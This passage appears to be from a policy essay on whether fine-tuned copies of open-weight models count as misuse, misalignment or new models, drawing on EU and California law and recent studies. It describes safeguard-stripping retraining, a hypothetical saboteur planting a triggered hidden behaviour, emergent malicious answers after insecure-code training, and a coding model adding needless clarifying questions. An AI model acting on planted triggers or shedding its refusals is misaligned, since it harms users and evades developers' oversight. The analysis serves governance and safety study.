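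Intention therefore matters under the Act, as it does in Google DeepMind's definition of misuse. Providers also have to foresee some misuse, but the wording limits their responsibility for what people do to a system afterwards. If light fine-tuning of an open-weight image model counts as a significant change, the original provider has a defence when someone makes abuse material with a retrained copy, even if the retraining was cheap and predictable.

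The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Shortly before the powers took effect, the evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

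On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their extra duties. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models. The last channel could be useful to a firm that finds a fault in a model it has fine-tuned.

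A small unit can't examine thousands of retrained copies, which is a practical reason to concentrate on the few companies that train the originals. The accounting firm isn't a provider, so it would have no reason to expect a request like those sent in August, and under this part of the Act nobody has to test its copy.

### California's two bills

California came closer to making original developers responsible for retrained copies. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered the largest models and their derivatives, including copies that other people had fine-tuned using compute below a set limit. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm from both, which would have given them a strong reason to study hostile retraining before publishing any weights.

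SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has no comparable category of derivatives. It mainly requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they handle the risks of their own models, and to report critical safety incidents. Neither bill was meant for accidents as small as one at an accounting firm, but SB 1047 would have kept a developer responsible for some changes that others made to its models.

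## How the classification decides whether value drift looks negligible

Neither the EU's one-third rule nor California's SB 53 requires anyone to check whether the accounting firm's copy has kept its original values. If anyone counts such a change, it will probably be a developer writing a risk assessment of its own models, and whether the developer includes the change depends largely on how it classifies it.

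### The cases side by side

The table applies the three tests for a retrained copy (who intended harm, whose values the copy acts on, and who controlled the change) to the main cases. The last column concerns the frozen-weights argument that a model's values don't drift as long as its developer doesn't change the weights.

| Case | Who made the change | Their aim | Result | Who intended harm? | Whose values? | Who controlled the change? | Does the frozen-weights argument survive? |
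| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss, in OpenAI's imitation of an attack | OpenAI | Measure the worst case | Almost no refusals, but abilities below the High threshold | Nobody | Those of whoever makes the request | OpenAI | For the published weights only |
| R1 1776 | Perplexity | Remove censorship | No censored answers to 10,030 questions, but some factual errors | Nobody | Perplexity's | Perplexity | For the original R1 only |
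| GPT-4o trained on insecure code | Betley and colleagues | Study narrow training | Malicious answers to unrelated questions | Nobody | No person's | The researchers, through OpenAI's service | For OpenAI's original only |
| The accounting firm's copy (hypothetical) | The firm | Get a better assistant | Weaker refusals | Only someone who exploits them | Those of whoever makes the request | The firm | For the original only |
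| Customers' versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 | The customers | Get specialised assistants | Unknown, as Anthropic didn't evaluate their alignment | Nobody, as far as is known | Unknown | The customers and Anthropic | For Anthropic's original only |
| A Claude with poisoned training data (hypothetical) | A saboteur | Plant a hidden behaviour | Harm when a trigger appears | The saboteur | The saboteur's | The saboteur, despite Anthropic's safeguards | Yes, but the values were bad at release |
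| Tay | Twitter users | Make it offensive | Offensive tweets, many of them repeated on request | The trolls | Unclear | Mainly Microsoft, which let it learn from strangers | No, because Microsoft meant it to learn in use |
| Composer | Cursor, using customers' reactions | Get better coding help | Too many clarifying questions, until Cursor corrected this | Nobody | No person's | Cursor | Only until the next release |

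The argument fails outright only for Tay. In most of the other rows, it holds for the original model but doesn't apply to the changed copy. An assessor could therefore accept the argument in almost every row and still know nothing about the copies whose values are different.

Leaving the poisoned Claude's weights unchanged would keep the saboteur's hidden behaviour as stable as everything else in the model, so a model can be dangerous without any value drift.

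### Misuse: a person is the cause

When someone deliberately retrains a downloaded model to be harmful, that person chooses the data, runs the training and wants the result, so it makes sense to look for remedies that work on people, such as guarding the weights and restricting access. Shah and colleagues point out that societies also have fairly effective institutions, such as laws and police forces, that make severe deliberate harm difficult or unattractive. The threat of prison may deter the person who would retrain a model, but it has no effect on the model itself.

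In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) call an AI system aligned, as a first approximation, if it tries to do what its "designers/users" want. On that definition, a copy that a criminal has retrained to help reliably with cyberattacks could count as aligned with the criminal. Classifying it as misaligned might then misdirect researchers, since better ways of making models do what their designers want would help the criminal too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that a catastrophic misuse of AGI would require a system aligned enough to follow its operator's plans. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of such misuse, and that a milder version of this trade-off may exist for today's systems.

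Much of the official and industry literature also classes deliberate changes as misuse. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) treats open-weight models that people have fine-tuned for harmful tasks as a problem of "downstream misuse". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, likewise put the deliberate removal of safeguards under misuse.

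But access controls are weakest for open models, which people have the most freedom to retrain. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for people without that skill to download and run. Running and fine-tuning the largest models still takes a lot of computing power, so they expect the risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Once the weights are public, the main remaining points of control are the platforms that distribute models and the companies that deploy them.

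The misuse position is of little use when nobody intends harm. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on examples of behaviour that was always appropriate in its own context. The models then repeated the behaviour in contexts where it was wrong.

| Test domain | Misaligned answers before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
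| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |

The researchers matched each training set with a test domain, so a typical customer would probably see a smaller effect. Still, there is no misuser to keep out, and anyone checking the training examples one at a time would have found nothing wrong. Tse and colleagues list the loss of safeguards through harmless fine-tuning as an accident, which seems right, but a security team has no obvious reason to look for such an accident.

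### Misalignment: the copy acts on bad values

If a hospital's retrained assistant suggests a dangerous dose, the nurse who reads the suggestion faces the same problem whether a saboteur or a careless contractor retrained it. On this view, the label should describe the system people are dealing with, and the system's history matters only as a clue to what else might be wrong with it.

Shah and colleagues' account of where misalignment comes from fits this position. One source is specification gaming, in which the training rewards something other than what the designers wanted. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training data but leads to unwanted behaviour in new situations. The experiments with well-behaved examples look like misgeneralisation. Either can happen whoever does the training, so there is no good reason to call the result misalignment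 if Google did the training but not if an accounting firm did.

The remedy is to test each copy separately, category by category, as *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) concludes. The paper compared 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B-it with the models they came from. In many categories, the copies had higher misalignment scores on average than their originals. But copies often differed from each other by more than the average had changed, even when they shared an original.

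One could object that the criminal's obedient copy can't usefully be called misaligned, because it does exactly what its latest designer wants. The phrase "designers/users" doesn't settle this because it doesn't specify whose wishes count when they conflict. An assessor could reasonably record the copy as aligned with the criminal and misaligned with the original developer, which is clumsy but keeps the copy in the count.

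Another objection is that evidence is lacking. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases the risk more than a proprietary release does, though they say they would add it if such evidence appeared. This is a fair position on AI systems that escape human control, but misalignment covers much more. The models trained on insecure code gave malicious advice without escaping human control. Tse and colleagues' accident category covers safeguards that wear away and flaws that spread from a shared original, and a malicious tendency that first appears during a customer's fine-tuning doesn't fit either description very well.

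Supporters of the two labels can agree about any particular copy and disagree mainly about which assessment should include it. Grace wrote that the bad outcome in the business-strategy example required both that Bob be a misuser and that the AI be misaligned. The same could be true of a copy that a saboteur trains and then passes on to others.

### Neither: a new model with a new developer

Perplexity published its version of R1 under a new name, and DeepSeek's R1 remained available and just as censored. It is natural to count these as two models, each with its own developer, and to say that neither had drifted.

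This approach has advantages. It places responsibility with the company that chose the training data and could have tested the result. It also avoids the question of whose intentions R1 1776 should satisfy, because only Perplexity's intentions count for Perplexity's model. EU law treats very large modifications similarly, and the approach matches how people talk about other products built from someone else's parts.

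But if a retrained copy counts as a new model, it has no test results. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes a released model that passes its safety evaluation but has derivatives that would have failed, with no mechanism for evaluating them before people use them. A developer can't treat the copy as a new model when asked about drift and as the same model when asked about testing. A new model has to be assessed from the beginning, and the accounting firm probably doesn't know that it is now responsible for doing this.

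### What it is that drifts

Whether it is true that "nothing has drifted" also depends on what "the model" means. It might mean a particular weight file, whatever model currently has a certain name, or the original and every copy descended from it.

A weight file can't drift, because it is a list of numbers and changing any of them makes a different file. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) makes the related point in favour of open models that a known version of one is "*fixed* by definition", so researchers can rely on it when they repeat an experiment. But this also makes the absence of drift true by definition, whatever people do with the weights. Cursor could retrain Composer every five hours for a year without any single file changing. Since the absence of drift in this sense holds in every possible case, it can't be evidence that the risk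 is low.

A named model can drift without outsiders being involved. OpenAI has used the name GPT-4o for at least three dated versions, and the default version may change with a new release. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* cites research on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which scores at recognising prime numbers differed by as much as 60% between versions released three months apart in 2023. The behaviour behind the name changed, even though each version could have had frozen weights.

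Names are a poor guide to retrained copies, however, because whoever retrains a model can usually choose what to call it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes licence wording that would require anyone who used a model to build and distribute another one to put the original's name at the start of the new name. This would help people trace a copy to its source, but it wouldn't apply to the accounting firm, which doesn't distribute its copy.

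Asking a copy to describe itself isn't reliable either. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* found that most models with emergent misalignment gave inconsistent accounts of themselves and often named the wrong developer. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 still described itself much as it had before, until the researchers asked it to answer as a Python string.

That leaves the whole family of copies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) has a workable rule for membership. A model is derived from another if it starts with that model's weights and is then trained further, compressed or merged. Sharing a design or some code isn't enough. By this rule, R1 1776 belongs to R1's family, regardless of its name or who is responsible for it.

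Researchers use the word "drift" for families of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) arranged 1.86 million models from the Hugging Face website into family trees and tracked their traits from parent to descendant. Licences drifted from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or "copyleft" ones (copyleft licences require people to share their changes on the same terms). Multilingual models drifted towards English only, and documentation got shorter. None of these traits is a value, but a family's values could drift in the same way. The typical values of a model's copies can change without any file changing, just as the average height of a country's adults can change over a century without any adult growing.

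The family is the most useful meaning when outsiders do the retraining, because people are affected by the copies they actually use. However, a model made by merging two others can belong to two families, so adding up the families would count it twice. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, argue that much of the literature assumes an answer to how many models there are without a framework for counting them, and they propose four levels of analysis. Assessors don't have to settle how models should be counted, but they should specify what they counted.

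### A million copies

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that 1,000,000 copies of an open model are in use and that outsiders have retrained 100,000 of them. They made 2,000 of those copies harmful on purpose and another 1,000 harmful by accident. The developer hasn't changed anything.

| What the assessor counts as harmful drift | Copies counted | Share of all copies | Harmful copies that exist |
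| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes to the developer's own copies | 0 | 0% | 3,000 |
| Accidental changes, as misalignment | 1,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Every harmful change | 3,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |

All three assessors have the same facts and make no mistakes in arithmetic. The amount of harm is also the same in every row.

Even the 0.3% figure covers only harmful drift. The other 97,000 retrained copies may include many like R1 1776, whose values someone changed on purpose without doing harm. If value drift means any change in values after release, the full figure could be anywhere from 0.3% to 10%.

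The choice of denominator can matter as much as the label. Among all retrained copies, 3% are harmful, and that figure is more relevant to a company about to install a copy made by a stranger. For a company that does its own retraining and means well, the more relevant figure is about 1%, the share that turned out harmful among the 98,000 copies nobody tried to make harmful.

Counting copies also treats a model on one hobbyist's laptop as equal to a model with a million users. If 0.3% of copies were harmful but the average harmful copy had ten times as many users as the average harmless one, nearly 3% of users would have a harmful copy. Harmful copies that nobody uses would lower that share. The kind of harm also matters, because one copy that gives real help with a biological weapon could be worse than all the others together.

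Moving copies from one label to another does no harm if another assessment covers them. A developer could report the 1,000 accidents under misalignment and the 2,000 deliberate cases under misuse, and a reader with both reports could add them. Separating them might even help, because the two groups need different remedies. But if the misalignment report leaves out the 2,000 because they are misuse, and the misuse report covers only what the model could help an attacker do, then nobody has assessed how those copies behave towards people who aren't attackers.

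Real assessments have gaps of this sort. OpenAI reported no tests of its retrained gpt-oss for deception, and Anthropic didn't evaluate the alignment of its customers' copies. Both companies were open about what they had measured. A reader would be misled only if they took a low rating for the developer's own model, or for an attacker's abilities, as a rating of every copy's values.

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI comes closer to a full count. It includes both deliberate and accidental loss of safeguards, and developers are supposed to consider the whole range of versions that others might make before they publish any weights. It is less complete on loss of control. It adopts a companion framework's red lines on that subject, but many of the companion's procedures assume that the developer controls how people use the model, so it's unclear who would notice if a retrained copy crossed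 a red line.

### What frozen weights establish, and for whom

People who use a model on its developer's own servers benefit most from frozen weights. If they know which version they are using, tests of that version are evidence about their model. Memory, context, hardware, software and any compression of the weights can still change what it does, but nobody has retrained it since the tests, which removes one large source of uncertainty.

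People who download the original weights and don't modify them get a similar assurance, but they need the test results for the model without the developer's filters. In the invented example, this group has 900,000 copies, and for them the claim that values haven't drifted is correct and useful.

The developer's frozen weights show only what the 100,000 retrained copies started from. This helps testers somewhat, because they can compare a copy with its original. A worst-case study may also put a rough limit on what the copy can do. But neither the starting point nor that limit gives users a reason to think a retrained copy still refuses the same requests as the original or is still as honest.

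A regulator or an insurer can't rely on the developer's assurance alone, because they care about all million copies. They would also need to know how many people retrain the model and how often the retraining goes wrong.

### Control and the choice to publish

A developer might reply that it should answer only for what it controls. It didn't choose the accounting firm's invoices, it can't inspect the firm's copy, and it will usually never learn that the copy exists. If it had to answer for every model descended from its own, it would have unlimited liability for strangers' decisions. Developers would then probably release fewer open models, which let outside researchers check a developer's claims, let hospitals keep patient data on their own machines, and allow versions for languages that large companies neglect. Firms might also be less careful with their own copies if they thought the developer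 was responsible.

This is a good argument against blaming the developer for everything, but it would let a developer reduce its responsibility by publishing its weights, which is riskier than keeping them and selling fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that a developer that sells fine-tuning this way can detect an attack through the service and cut off the attacker. That control would make the developer responsible for its customers' copies, but if it gave up the control by publishing the weights, it would be responsible for none of them.

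But the developer chose to publish the weights, and it made that irreversible choice while it still had full control. Tse and colleagues therefore support a full release only when the remaining risk is acceptable for both the original model and its likely modified versions. They also describe intermediate steps. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The argument from choice doesn't apply to theft, because a developer whose weights are stolen chose at most how well to guard them.

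Publishing a model doesn't make its developer responsible for everything others do with it. Tse and colleagues regard it as unsettled who should answer when people modify open models for harmful purposes. For accidents, the results for the fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma models suggest a sensible way to divide the testing. A developer can run trial fine-tuning before release to measure the average shift. But the copies varied a great deal, and only whoever holds a particular copy can measure how much it shifted.

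In the invented example, about one in a hundred well-meant retrainings produces a harmful copy. A developer that made 500 trial copies would expect about five to be harmful. It couldn't predict which firms would later produce a harmful copy, but it could publish the rate, describe the failures and supply a test for them. The accounting firm would then know to run the test.
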